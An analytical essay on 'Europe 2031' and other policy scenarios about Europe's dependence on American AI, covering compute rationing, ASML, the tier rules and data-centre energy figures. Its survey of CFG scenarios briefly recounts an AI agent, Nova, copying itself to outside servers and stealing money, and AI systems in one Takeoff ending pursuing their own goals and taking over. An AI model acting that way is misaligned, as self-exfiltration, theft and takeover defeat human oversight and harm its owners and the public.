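In January 2028, the fictional Helios is still about 18 months behind the best American models. But progress has accelerated, so 18 months now covers several generations of models instead of one. A programmer at a French bank isn't allowed to upload anything of substance to Atlas and finds Helios worse, so he runs Atlas on his own laptop and copies files back and forth.

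In May the shortage of computing power reaches ASML. The company has raised its output of EUV machines from 60 to 85 a year, which is still far too few. To raise it faster, more than 5,000 suppliers would have to increase their output too. China cannot buy these machines, but ASML still sells it an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Washington wants ASML to stop selling China DUV machines and to stop servicing machines already there.

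The Dutch government refuses and asks for support. The Commission backs it, but some member states fear American retaliation. Japan and South Korea, which depend on American military protection, decline to coordinate. Washington then threatens to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. It used this rule against Huawei in 2020. Sanctions on ASML would hurt American chipmaking too, but the company cannot risk assuming that Washington is bluffing. The Dutch give way, and Europe gets nothing in return.

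This episode results from the rivalry between the United States and China and hardly follows from the ransomware wave. It could happen even if Europe had made no mistakes about AI. It requires that ASML rely on American technology it cannot replace and that Europe's other governments leave the Dutch on their own.

The claim that Europe gets nothing also seems inconsistent with the next chapter. Eleven months later, the Netherlands is on Washington's list of favoured countries, but most of the EU is not. The story does not connect the two events, but a reader might well conclude that the Dutch had made a separate bargain.

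### 2029: rationing

Demand for AI exceeds the supply of computing power in early 2029. American companies operate 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, about the share that five of them owned at the end of 2025. The US government objects that this capacity is making foreign companies and armies stronger. In April it introduces the fictional Frontier Inference Services Rule, which limits how much each group of countries may use the best American models.

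Tier 1 countries, which have unrestricted commercial access, are close allies, including the United Kingdom and the other English-speaking intelligence partners, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Tier 3 consists of adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran, which get no access by default. Most of Europe is in Tier 2, a group of roughly 100 countries that are together allowed at most 25 per cent of all use of frontier models. American officials also judge each licence individually, partly by how well the customer's country fits US security interests.

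Europe's use halves in the scenario because it must share the cap with the 80 or so other Tier 2 countries. European customers already account for nearly a quarter of all use, say 24 units out of every 100. Suppose the other Tier 2 countries use another 24. Tier 2 then uses 48 units, but the cap allows it only 25. If every country takes the same proportional cut, each keeps 25/48, or 52 per cent, of its former use, and Europe falls from 24 units to 12.5.

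The second 24 is an assumption for the example, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Use by other Tier 2 countries (units) | All Tier 2 use before the rule | Europe's use after the rule | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20 | 17% |
| 12 | 36 | 16.7 | 31% |
| 24 | 48 | 12.5 | 48% |
| 36 | 60 | 10 | 58% |

The calculation also assumes that total use stays at 100, so users in the United States or another Tier 1 country must take over the 23 units that Tier 2 gives up. If nobody did, the total would shrink and the cap with it. Tier 1's 52 units would then have to be 75 per cent of the new total, leaving 17.3 for Tier 2, including only 8.7 for Europe. In the scenario, there is enough demand for the 23 units because American demand is unmet and the developers want more capacity for their own research.

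A cap on Europe's share of use becomes less severe if total use grows. In the scenario, American AI capacity rises from 118.5 GW in April 2029 to 219.9 GW in March 2031. If use of the models grows in proportion, Europe's 12.5 per cent share in March 2031 would equal about 23 per cent of the April 2029 total, nearly what Europe had before the rule. European companies would still fall behind American competitors with far more access to AI, but they could again run the agents they relied on in 2029.

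The rule also needs a legal basis. When the real Commerce Department restricted remote use of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its authority to do so was doubtful. Congress would probably have to settle the question of authority before a rule like the scenario's could survive in court.

### Why a boycott does not work

In the scenario, Europe cannot pressure the American companies by threatening to take its business elsewhere, as a large customer normally can, because they have more customers than they can serve. Suppose they can supply 100 units and customers want 130 at the current price. If Europe withdraws its 24, demand is still 106, and the companies still sell all 100. If customers had wanted only 110, the same boycott would have cut demand to 86 and left 14 units unsold. The threat works only when unmet demand is smaller than Europe's purchases. Once the rule is in force, Europe buys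 only 12.5 units, so it has even less to withdraw.

The customers who would replace the Europeans might pay somewhat less, so a boycott could still cost the AI companies some revenue. The companies worry about losing Europe as a future market and privately ask the White House to change course, but they say nothing in public because they need the government's goodwill. A boycott would also require Europe to give up models that its companies have built their operations around, when the European alternatives are almost two years behind.

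Juijn applies the same reasoning to regulation. He told Science|Business that the AI Act is based on the assumption that American providers will accept European rules to keep European customers, but that they will have little reason to do so if computing power becomes very scarce.

The fictional Commission looks for another way to retaliate and opens its first case under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a real EU law against economic pressure. After four months it finds that the American rule is coercion. Tariffs on American cloud services would raise the price of what Europe is short of, and the sovereignty regulation already keeps American companies out of much public procurement. The proposed measures therefore target intellectual property, takeovers and ASML's deliveries to chip factories in Arizona. They fail to get the required majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the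 Baltic states vote against them and Italy abstains.

### 2030: takeovers and debt

The economic gap opens before the rationing begins. In the scenario's August 2028, the American economy is growing by 3.8 per cent and the European one by 1.6 per cent, although Europe still has access to largely the same models. Europe 2031 gives three reasons: the companies that earn the profits are American, European firms adopt AI more slowly, and those that do adopt it take years to reorganise around it. Labour law keeps people in jobs that AI agents mostly do, and one of Caroline's former classmates works only three hours a day.

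None of these causes is a lack of access. By the story's logic, Europe would still have fallen behind, though more slowly, even with guaranteed access to every American model. Rationing in 2029 makes things worse by raising costs for companies that were already struggling to compete.

In June 2030 Atlas, which is worth $13 trillion, is looking for factories in which to build robots. It tries to buy Germany's largest carmaker, which has lost 80 per cent of its market value, mostly because of Chinese competition, and is now worth €18 billion. Berlin blocks the purchase, and within 72 hours the White House announces very high tariffs on European cars. Three weeks later the two companies present a "partnership" in which the German state holds 20 per cent and Atlas has operational control. Similar takeovers follow. Washington gets its way here with tariffs, which it could use against Europe today,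 however much computing power Europe had.

Public finances then weaken because profits and wages that European governments used to tax now go to American companies, unemployment raises spending, and the worldwide AI boom pushes up interest rates. France's corporate tax revenue falls by 9 per cent, and interest takes up 12 per cent of its budget by September. Rating agencies downgrade Italy, Spain and Greece. Chinese state-backed lenders offer loans to Portugal, Greece and a Spanish region on terms no European institution can match. By early 2031 savers are moving money out of Italian and Greek banks faster than the European Central Bank can replace it.

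This is the biggest leap in the scenario. It requires AI to have strong effects on growth, employment and interest rates within about two years, and governments to find no way of taxing the profits in that time. The starting point is realistic, since France's debts were already large in 2026.

### 2031: the ultimatum

China's lending worries Washington because Europe still has ASML. If Europe moved closer to Beijing, China might get EUV machines and catch up in chips. In March 2031 the US vice-president proposes to the Dutch, German and French leaders that ASML become part of a Dutch-American holding company. Washington would have the controlling vote over exports, customers and technology transfers. In return it offers a huge investment in new factories in the United States and payments to European citizens from American AI profits, starting at perhaps €100 per person per year.

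The three leaders decline without telling the rest of the EU. The White House then publishes the offer and threatens to drop the EU to Tier 3, cutting it off from all American AI, if it refuses. Beijing responds by threatening to restrict rare metals and robots if the Dutch sign.

Europe now has three options:

- It can sign with Washington. It gives up its only means of pressure and becomes an American protectorate in all but name, while China may cut off supplies to its remaining industry.
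- It can sign with Beijing. Chinese money might save southern Europe's budgets, but Europe would depend on China for its future and face American retaliation, with the loss of AI only the beginning.
- It can sign with neither. It then risks losing American AI and Chinese materials at once, and the Union would probably break apart.

The ultimatum works only if Washington can do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without American AI. Europe 2031 meets that condition by having the United States stockpile EUV machines and maintenance expertise through its Taiwanese partners. The scenario also depends on ASML having no competitor for another five years and on Europe's leaders being divided. In the story, the German and Polish leaders want the American deal, the Spanish leader prefers China, and the French president wants to refuse both.

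Caroline, asked for her opinion in a corridor, recommends the Americans. The chapter ends before the leaders decide, and the reader never learns their decision. Schaefer reports that the EU gives in and loses ASML, but Caroline later says only that Europe badly mishandled the company.

In the scenario's figures, the United States has 12.4 times as much AI capacity as Europe in January 2025 and 12.3 times as much in March 2031. Europe's position worsens even though the ratio barely changes, because far more of its economy runs on AI and Washington has learned to exploit its lead.

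### The five recommendations

The epilogue takes place in June 2034 in New Mexico, where an AI system interviews Caroline about her years in Brussels. Her answers give the reasoning behind the five recommendations in the Europe 2031 summary.

1. Europe should invest in computing power, energy and semiconductors on a scale it has never attempted in peacetime. It should bring tens of gigawatts of data centres onto its soil, partly with American companies, in exchange for European jurisdiction and guaranteed access. Caroline thinks Europe could have reached 15 or even 20 per cent of the world's compute in five years, enough to serve most of its own customers. The risk of losing so much capacity would have deterred Washington. She would have attracted the American companies with speed, by cutting permit times from two years to three months, because they had money but were in a hurry.

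2. The Netherlands, Germany and France should form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Most of these have something the AI supply chain needs, and Caroline blames the defeat over ASML on trying to coordinate 27 member states. A smaller group would be quicker, but Japan and South Korea are also the countries that turn the Dutch down in 2028. She concedes that each has a complicated relationship with Washington.

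3. Governments should reform labour markets along Danish lines. Under "flexicurity", companies can dismiss workers more easily, and the state provides generous income support and retraining. Companies could then reorganise around AI before foreign competitors put them out of business. This addresses the growth gap of 2028 more directly than any guarantee of access would.

4. Europe should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI. The authors consider it unlikely that it can still compete in large language models. In the story, the Frontier AI Initiative does promising work on "world models", which help robots to handle the physical world, until Atlas hires away four of its best researchers. Caroline's lesson is that Europe should have screened foreign investment, opened up industrial data and connected the researchers with manufacturers.

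5. Political leaders and social movements should offer a positive vision of what AI can do for society. Caroline regrets that every memo she wrote began with what Europe was about to lose. Voters will not put up with years of disruption only to avoid something worse. The authors admit that they have not attempted such a vision themselves.

Caroline is unsure whether any leader could have done all this and stayed in office. Populists might have won the next election and reversed the policy. She would have slowed AI down if she could, but Europe could not make the United States or China slow down.

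The summary of Europe 2031 attributes the failure to incentives and institutions, and Caroline at first says the same. When the interviewer tells her he does not believe this is what she feels, she loses her temper and blames Europe's leaders for a lack of courage. She points out that governments broke their own rules during the Covid pandemic and again after Russia invaded Ukraine. In both cases, though, voters could see the emergency, whereas the leaders in the story would have had to act before theirs was visible.

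### How Brussels and the capitals received it

Schaefer found that within two weeks the scenario was "the talk of the town" in Brussels technology circles. Juijn said it caught on because it expressed a frustration many people already felt. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface agreed that European policymakers had been too quick to dismiss competition at the frontier without admitting how risky that bet was.

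Specialists were more critical of the remedies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objected on safety grounds to copying the American model of giant data centres. He also thought Europe 2031 overlooked European successes, such as the code of practice for large AI models. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that spending public money on data centres with American partners would create "a false sense of security", and preferred building on lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Juijn replied that few European companies can build at the necessary scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to an American data centre on its own soil.

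Others disliked the genre. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, objected to the power such stories have acquired. Pearl, who has written a book of hypothetical scenarios, also cited a piece about white-collar unemployment that had moved share prices.

In early July, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the president of the European Council for a special summit on AI (Visser, 2026, *Europarlementariërs eisen Europese ai-top*). The scenario may have contributed to the request, but the cut-off of Anthropic's models three weeks earlier was enough reason to make it.

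The Dutch government has given the clearest response of any national government. On 6 November it sent parliament a letter about the scenario and a national AI plan, published in 1848.nl's *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). The letter endorsed what it called their shared core message, that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their future. Van Baarsen and Bakker appear to have worked on both texts, which would help explain why they agree. The ZZD-coalitie, a Dutch civil-society coalition, complained that a narrow set of interests, including Europe 2031, was shaping the government's AI policy while public concerns about very large data centres went unheard.

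## Other scenarios for Europe's position

Europe 2031 follows a single path, in which AI advances quickly, strong open models disappear and the United States rations access. Three other sets of scenarios start from different assumptions, and Europe does much better in some of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, varies how AI develops. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, varies Europe's access to the newest models and the role of AI in daily life. Deloitte, a consultancy, varies Europe's digital sovereignty and the effect of technology on jobs.

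### Five ways AI could develop

*Advanced AI*, written for CFG (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), describes five scenarios, each with two endings. To develop them, CFG listed 25 factors, kept the nine that seemed most relevant to policy and most independent of each other, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Another is whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

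None of the nine questions is about Europe's own position, and the EU appears in them only as a possible signatory of a global safety agreement. What happens to Europe in the stories therefore reflects the writers' judgement more than the method. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Such a future would be one of the best for a European hospital that runs a downloaded model.

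In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data in 2026, AI agents remain unreliable and American investment dries up. A European company almost catches up with the leaders. In one ending, cheap models come into everyday use. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a strong open model and attack shops, logistics companies and local governments. The US, the EU and China then ban the publication of large models. The scenario is now outdated because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, whereas the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* finds that AI systems already work with high autonomy in 2026 and surpass experts in some domains. Progress could still plateau, but at a much higher level of capability.

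In Big AI, three American companies hold about 85 per cent of the market for advanced systems by mid-2027. When the EU tries to tighten its data-protection rules, the companies warn that they may have to reduce their service or leave, and after months of talks the EU weakens its proposal. The US government has no part in the threat, and the companies go on to treat American states the same way. Europe's gigafactories match the largest American data centres, but its models still trail by 12 to 18 months because the leading companies also have the users, the data and the popular products.

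The Arms Race is the scenario closest to Europe 2031. Washington and Beijing each combine their leading AI companies in a secret military project. In 2027 the United States, without warning Europe, stops European companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China. When the Commission president publicly hints at the American project, Washington threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders tone down their criticism. In one ending, war breaks out over Taiwan. In the other, European and neutral inspectors monitor an uneasy truce, and the EU wins acceptance for its own advanced AI by arguing that it cannot monitor what it does not understand.

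Daan Juijn co-wrote both this story and Europe 2031, which partly explains their resemblance. In both scenarios Washington overrides the Dutch on chipmaking equipment, but because they share an author, they don't count as two independent opinions that this will happen.

In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000. This incident and later warnings about bioweapons lead the US and China to restrict the public release of more capable models and ban large open ones. Neither European nor American customers get the newest models. In the better ending, the members of a treaty, including the EU, share the revenue from a 25 per cent tax on licensed AI companies. In the worse one, European safety researchers cannot test the models they are supposed to make safe, and the US and China drift back into competition.

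In Takeoff, AI systems automate AI research. A Chinese company publishes very powerful models, and the EU moves closer to Beijing and stops trying to build a European champion. By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations. Europe has plenty of access to AI, but in one ending the systems turn out to have goals of their own and take over.

Faster progress therefore does not always mean less access. Open models remain available in Takeoff, where progress is fastest, because a Chinese company wants to counter American dominance. In the Arms Race, they stop being released because the Chinese government wants to keep them secret. A European plan that relies on downloaded models depends on whether AI companies and their governments keep releasing them.

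CFG's study with RAND Europe looks at Europe more directly. Negele and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They estimate that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Europe could in theory use its market and chipmaking equipment as leverage, but they expect partners to be wary of spreading more transformative systems. Their main recommendation is that the Commission president ask someone with the authority of Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness still shapes EU policy, to report within months on which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself.

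### Policies meant to work in all five

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policies that should help Europe in any of the five futures. They include unified capital markets, AI-powered cyber defence and a "CERN for AI", a large public research institution modelled on the physics laboratory.

Seven staff members independently assessed more than forty proposals. They scored each from one to three for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each future. They also recorded how confident they were and chose their ten favourites. If three or more saw serious drawbacks to a proposal in a particular future, CFG flagged it as controversial but could still keep it.

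The published verdicts on the five futures are words such as "critical", "important" and "valuable", without numbers. None describes a policy as harmful in any future. This is partly a result of selection, but seven colleagues who work with the same scenarios may also share blind spots. CFG calls the scores indicative.

One proposal is to create "special compute zones", where developers could build AI data centres and their power supply under simpler rules. Old coal plants would be good sites because they have strong grid connections. The staff rated the idea very urgent, moderately feasible and moderately difficult.

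The zones would do a different job in each future:

- In the Plateau, investors lose interest in giant data centres, and capable models run on laptops. Some zones might stay empty, but governments would lose little because they had changed the rules and left the spending to private companies.
- In Big AI, CFG values the zones as a source of alternatives to foreign cloud providers. It would also let foreign companies build commercial data centres there, however, and the companies with the most money to do so are American.
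- In the Arms Race, European data centres could run downloaded Chinese models if Washington withdrew the American ones. The models would slowly become outdated, because Chinese companies have stopped publishing new ones.
- In Diplomacy, the data centres could host safety research and inspections of foreign models. That requires much better security than a faster permit provides.
- In Takeoff, the number of chips would limit how many copies of the published models Europe could run. Progress is so fast that only data centres already in operation would help.

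The zones are useful in every scenario, but they may not be enough in those where Europe needs them most. CFG presents them as a way to meet the Commission's target of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. In Europe 2031, American AI capacity grows by about 38 per cent a year between April 2029 and March 2031. Europe could therefore meet its target and still fall further behind, unless its AI data centres grew much faster than its other data centres.

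The method also favours moderate policies. CFG says it preferred robust and feasible policies to those that suit one scenario or face strong political resistance, but it gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Suppose policy A is worth 2 points in each of five futures, while policy B, perhaps a stockpile of AI chips in case of an embargo, is worth 10 points in the worst future and nothing in the other four. A looks more robust, but both are worth 2 points on average if the futures are equally likely, and B is better if the worst one has more than a one-in-five chance.

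*AI National Security Scenarios*, by contrast, urges governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios immediately, because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. The paper is by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and is based on an exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office.

CFG would reply that governments should adopt its policies together rather than pick their favourites. For example, Europe's position in chipmaking equipment gives it little leverage while other countries can retaliate by cutting off energy or raw materials. But CFG's staff gave reducing those dependencies the lowest score for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty. Protection in the Arms Race scenario therefore depends on one of the policies that governments are least likely to carry out. The twenty policies are a sensible minimum, but I would not count on them to protect Europe from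 losing access to frontier AI.

### Access for everyone, or for two powers

*From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) presents four scenarios that Clingendael wrote for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. They are based on expert interviews and a workshop with researchers, officials and people from the AI industry. The scenarios are set three to five years ahead and differ in whether the Netherlands and the EU have access to the newest AI, and whether AI becomes much more common in daily life.

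The team developed the three scenarios that differ most from the present. The scenario it dropped, in which Europe has little access and AI develops less disruptively, was closest to the situation in 2025. The team also excluded AGI, so even its most disruptive scenarios are milder than CFG's Takeoff.

"AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam" describes a world of open models that everyone can access, including terrorists. A swarm of drones that reroutes itself to avoid jamming hits five container ships, and the police do not know who sent it. Small groups gain weapons that only armies used to have, and states become more willing to strike first. Attackers could also overload the radar that keeps Dutch airspace safe.

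In "A Fragile Power (Im)Balance", AI agents are everywhere. The US and China dominate closed military AI, but the Netherlands and the Gulf states have competitive second-tier models. The military danger is that weapons can suddenly become obsolete. The United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap energy weapon that disables missiles. Within weeks, China copies it and secretly passes it to Russia, which makes Ukraine's attack drones and missiles useless. A European breakthrough could reverse the balance just as quickly.

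"White Flag Festival" begins in late 2025, when President Trump tells the EU to give up Chinese technology and most of its ethical AI rules or lose American AI. The EU complies, and American systems spread throughout its economy. When European politicians propose taxing AI products, Trump threatens to leave NATO. European armies have only second-tier technology and do not control the systems that modern warfare depends on. Countries that chose China fare no better, as Beijing uses software updates to take control of Russia's automated industry and paralyses power grids and logistics in regions that resist.

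Gomes and colleagues rate how much each scenario would harm six Dutch security interests, such as territory, the economy and the international legal order. They rate the harm as "high" for all six in White Flag Festival, and as "medium" for five and "low" for one in the Rotterdam scenario. They therefore judge dependence on a foreign power to be worse for Dutch security than a world in which terrorists have advanced AI. The ratings are estimates, and readers who worry more about bioweapons might well reverse the order.

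White Flag Festival is confusingly grouped with the futures in which Europe lacks "access" to the latest AI, even though Europeans in the story use American AI for almost everything. Europe doesn't own or legally control the technology, and can use it only with Washington's consent. Washington gets its way by threatening to withdraw that consent, without ever doing so. The blackout at the end of the story happens because AI has overloaded the power grid.

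### Prosperity with and without sovereignty

*The future of technology in Europe*, written by Bish and Gentner for Deloitte, presents four scenarios set about ten years ahead. Their team collected 90 factors from interviews, trend analysis and AI prediction models, and identified 27 as both influential and uncertain. It reduced these to two questions, which form the axes of the scenarios: how sovereign digital Europe will be, and how new technologies will change the labour market. The scenarios also differ in regulation, innovation and geopolitics, but all four assume that AI will be deeply embedded in every sector.

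If Europe is sovereign and workers adapt well, it becomes a "digital global market leader" in specialised industrial technology. Its technology industry's annual revenue nearly doubles to more than €3 trillion. If Europe is neither sovereign nor adaptable, it faces a "digital relegation battle". Revenue halves to €750 billion, while €800 billion a year goes abroad in licences and platform fees.

Two of the scenarios are mixed. As a "digital talent factory", Europe develops technology for American and Asian owners, and its revenue grows by over 60 per cent to €2.4 trillion. With "European digital champions", strict buy-European rules protect local products that sell poorly elsewhere, revenue stagnates at just over €1.5 trillion, and many workers lose their jobs. Europe is richer without sovereignty in this comparison, whereas in Europe 2031 its dependence contributes to its ruin.

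The difference comes mostly from the assumption that nobody threatens to cut off the talent factory, so its dependence costs little. If a foreign government did, the €2.4 trillion would be at risk. The revenue figures also come from simulations that Deloitte originally built to forecast growth up to 2030. Deloitte sells strategic advice, so it benefits from the article's conclusion that technology companies must regularly review their strategies. The article is still a useful reminder that buying European can be expensive.

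### Dependence, blocs and division

The table compares the scenarios on five points. "Not specified" means that the point plays no clear part in the story.

| Scenario | AI progress | Open models | US behaviour | European unity | Outcome for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 | Fast | Restricted from 2027 | Rations access, then threatens a cut-off | Weak | Must choose between Washington, Beijing and neither |
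| Özcan and colleagues: Plateau | Stalls, with a late jump in one ending | Survive; large ones banned in one ending | Absorbed by recession and trade war | Joint cyber police in one ending | Nearly catches up |
| Özcan and colleagues: Big AI | Fast | Restricted | Companies threaten to leave | Disputes over gigafactories | Weakens its rules to keep access |
| Özcan and colleagues: Arms Race | Fast, mostly military | China stops publishing | Threatens to withdraw AI products | A few states partly back China's proposal | Bystander to a war, or a third bloc |
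| Özcan and colleagues: Diplomacy | Fast, with limits on release | Large ones banned | Makes a deal with China | Joint safety research | Treaty partner, or shut out of frontier research |
| Özcan and colleagues: Takeoff | Fastest | Survive | Backs its leading companies | Not specified | Ample access, uncertain human control |
| Gomes and colleagues: Rotterdam | Slower than hoped | Dominant | Erratic | Not specified | Access, but also attacks |
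| Gomes and colleagues: Power (Im)Balance | Fast | Survive | Overconfident and unpredictable | Regions compete | Second-tier competitor |
| Gomes and colleagues: White Flag Festival | Fast | Survive, but inferior | Issues an ultimatum | EU gives in as a whole | Dependent on the US |
| Bish and Gentner: market leader | AI in every sector | Not specified | Not specified | National approaches aligned | Sovereign and prosperous |
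| Bish and Gentner: talent factory | AI in every sector | Not specified | Companies invest heavily | Not specified | Prosperous but dependent |
| Bish and Gentner: digital champions | AI in every sector | Not specified | Not specified | Tensions between states | Sovereign but stagnant |
| Bish and Gentner: relegation battle | AI in every sector | Not specified | Companies evade regulation | Weak | Poor and dependent |

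The scenarios show that dependence on one supplier state, a world split into blocs and a divided Europe can each occur without the others, although people often describe these bad outcomes for Europe as if they were the same.

In Big AI, Europe depends on American companies, but the world isn't formally divided into blocs. In the talent factory scenario, Europe also depends on foreign owners, but they come from both Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, so no single government controls them all. In the Arms Race, the truce splits the world into three blocs, and Europe leads one of them. In the digital champions scenario, Europe is sovereign, but its member states quarrel over the burdens of sovereignty, and its well-paid digital workers live in a different economy from everyone else. In White Flag Festival, Europe is dependent in a world of two blocs, but the EU surrenders as a whole.

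A second supplier is a good remedy for dependence on one state, but it works less well if the world is divided into blocs, because the United States may punish Europe for buying from China. A second supplier also does little to help if Europe's governments cannot agree on a response. To address this, CFG suggests that the EU make decisions about semiconductors by qualified majority, so that a foreign power could not block them by putting pressure on one member state.

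### How much weight scenarios can bear

None of these scenarios comes with a tested probability. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls its scenarios "not predictive", Gomes and colleagues describe what could happen and reject forecasting, and Bish and Gentner call their scenarios deliberately extreme. The number of scenarios that end badly is not a risk estimate, partly because of how they were selected. CFG's *The future of AI* explains that its five futures were meant to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, and Clingendael dropped the future that most resembled the present.

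Organisations promoting their work sometimes treat their own choice of scenarios as evidence about which futures are possible. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* points out that all its scenarios involve significant transformation. But the Centre chose the scenarios, so this cannot show that other futures are impossible. The press release also makes a better argument, based on what existing AI systems could do without further breakthroughs, which does not depend on the choice of scenarios.

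Names, dates and a chain of causes can also make a scenario feel more likely than a bare claim, although every extra step makes it less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the scenario has about a 17 per cent chance.

CFG's scenarios, finished in April 2025, had Washington threatening to withdraw AI products from Europe in 2027. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 partly matched this. It showed that the US government was willing to cut off foreign users, though it did so over a security flaw and not to punish Europe. Big AI was wrong about European gigafactories, which it had coming online in early 2026, when the real ones were still plans. These two comparisons are little evidence of how accurate the rest will be.

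Scenarios are useful for finding the assumptions a policy depends on. A plan to use ASML as leverage fails in "A Fragile Power (Im)Balance", where China's lithography industry has overtaken the company. A plan to run downloaded models runs into difficulties in "Arms Race", and a plan to comply with American demands leads to "White Flag Festival". A government can ask what it would do next in each of these futures without knowing how likely they are.

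## Hosting data centres in exchange for guaranteed access

Europe 2031 proposes, as its main remedy, a trade with the American AI companies. European governments would let them build data centres quickly, in special zones with short permit procedures and a reliable power supply. The sites would be subject to European law, and European customers would be guaranteed continued access to the best American models. If Washington later broke the deal, it would risk losing the sites. The hope in Europe 2031 is that this risk would be enough to deter it.

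The idea of hosting data centres in exchange for access dates back to at least July 2025, when RAND advised the European Commission to pursue "strategic indispensability" instead of sovereignty in every layer of the technology. Europe would build infrastructure that AI depends on and use it to negotiate continued access to chips and models. RAND also recommended that the EU set its targets as a share of world capacity.

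Daan Juijn presents the trade as second best. He told Science|Business that he would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power, but no longer considers that feasible. European cloud companies need time to grow, and American ones would fill the gap in the meantime. Under the plan, Europe would give up sovereignty in the sense of ownership but try to secure legal control and dependable use.

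### From 2 GW to 55 GW

The size of the plan is based on Europe 2031's forecast that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. The forecast draws heavily on the work of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which had forecast 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 lowers that figure because chipmaking bottlenecks are slowing growth. World AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. By 2031, annual growth would slow to only 25%.

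The forecast includes a check on whether the world could make that many chips. About 700 EUV machines should exist by 2031, and in theory they could print enough chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, it would be enough for 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast requires.

Europe has about 2 GW of capacity at the end of 2026. On present plans, it reaches almost 21 GW by 2031, a little over 5 per cent of the world total. The hosting plan aims for 15 per cent, or about 55 GW. Capacity would have to multiply by 27.5 in five years, an average growth rate of 94 per cent a year. Present plans require 60 per cent a year, and the Commission's target for all data centres requires at most 25 per cent.

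Growth would be uneven because large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity to open in 2030 and 2031. The plan adds 34 GW to the default path, and connecting that much in two years would mean adding about 1.4 GW a month, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors every two months.

A 55 GW fleet of data centres running at full power all year would use about 480 TWh, which is more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024, as Frederike Kaltheuner points out. Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, debated the scenario with the scenario's co-author Maximilian Negele on the podcast that accompanies Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* Data centres rarely run at full power, so 480 TWh is an upper limit, but the grid must still be able to supply all 55 GW when they do.

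The starting and final figures in this calculation are both uncertain. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it will be about 66 GW at the end of the year, and Europe's 2 GW will be 3 per cent of it instead of the usual 5. Europe would then have to increase its share fivefold to reach 15 per cent.

The 21 GW forecast is also uncertain because it assumes companies will build most of what they have announced. AI World counts 101 publicly known projects in Europe, and the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations among them would lower the total considerably. The count might also include one large Dutch project twice, under its own name and as a future EU gigafactory.

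AI World's figures for France are hard to reconcile with the forecast, although both rely on the scenario's list of projects. AI World expects France to have 2.4 GW by 2031, or 35.3 per cent of the continent's capacity, which implies 6.8 GW for all of Europe. In the forecast, France has 37 per cent of almost 21 GW, or about 7.7 GW. The two totals may cover different things. If the lower total is right, the plan requires eight times as much capacity as Europe is on course to have, rather than two and a half times.

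### Why the International Energy Agency expects less

If all 373 GW ran continuously, they would use about 3,270 TWh a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that all the world's data centres, including those unrelated to AI, will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

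Part of the difference arises because the two figures are a year apart. If AI compute grows by a quarter in 2031, the Europe 2031 forecast implies about 298 GW at the end of 2030, or 2,610 TWh a year at full load. Data centres also draw less than their rated capacity on average, because some chips sit idle and operators keep a reserve. At an assumed average load of 60 per cent, 298 GW would use about 1,570 TWh a year. The total for 2030 would be lower still, because many of those sites would open during the year.

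The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase by 2030, or some 390 TWh, to AI facilities. Even if AI already accounted for half of all use in 2025, it would use only about 630 TWh in 2030.

Europe 2031 bases its forecast mainly on how many AI chips the world can produce, while the IEA also considers whether data centres can get the power to run them. The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth. Its figure could be too low if governments build grids faster than under current policies, or if companies generate more of their own power.

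The 15 per cent target shrinks along with the world total:

| Basis | World AI capacity | 15 per cent of it | Yearly growth needed from 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 forecast, end of 2031 | 373 GW | 55 GW | 94% |
| Europe 2031 forecast, end of 2030 | 298 GW | 45 GW | 118% |
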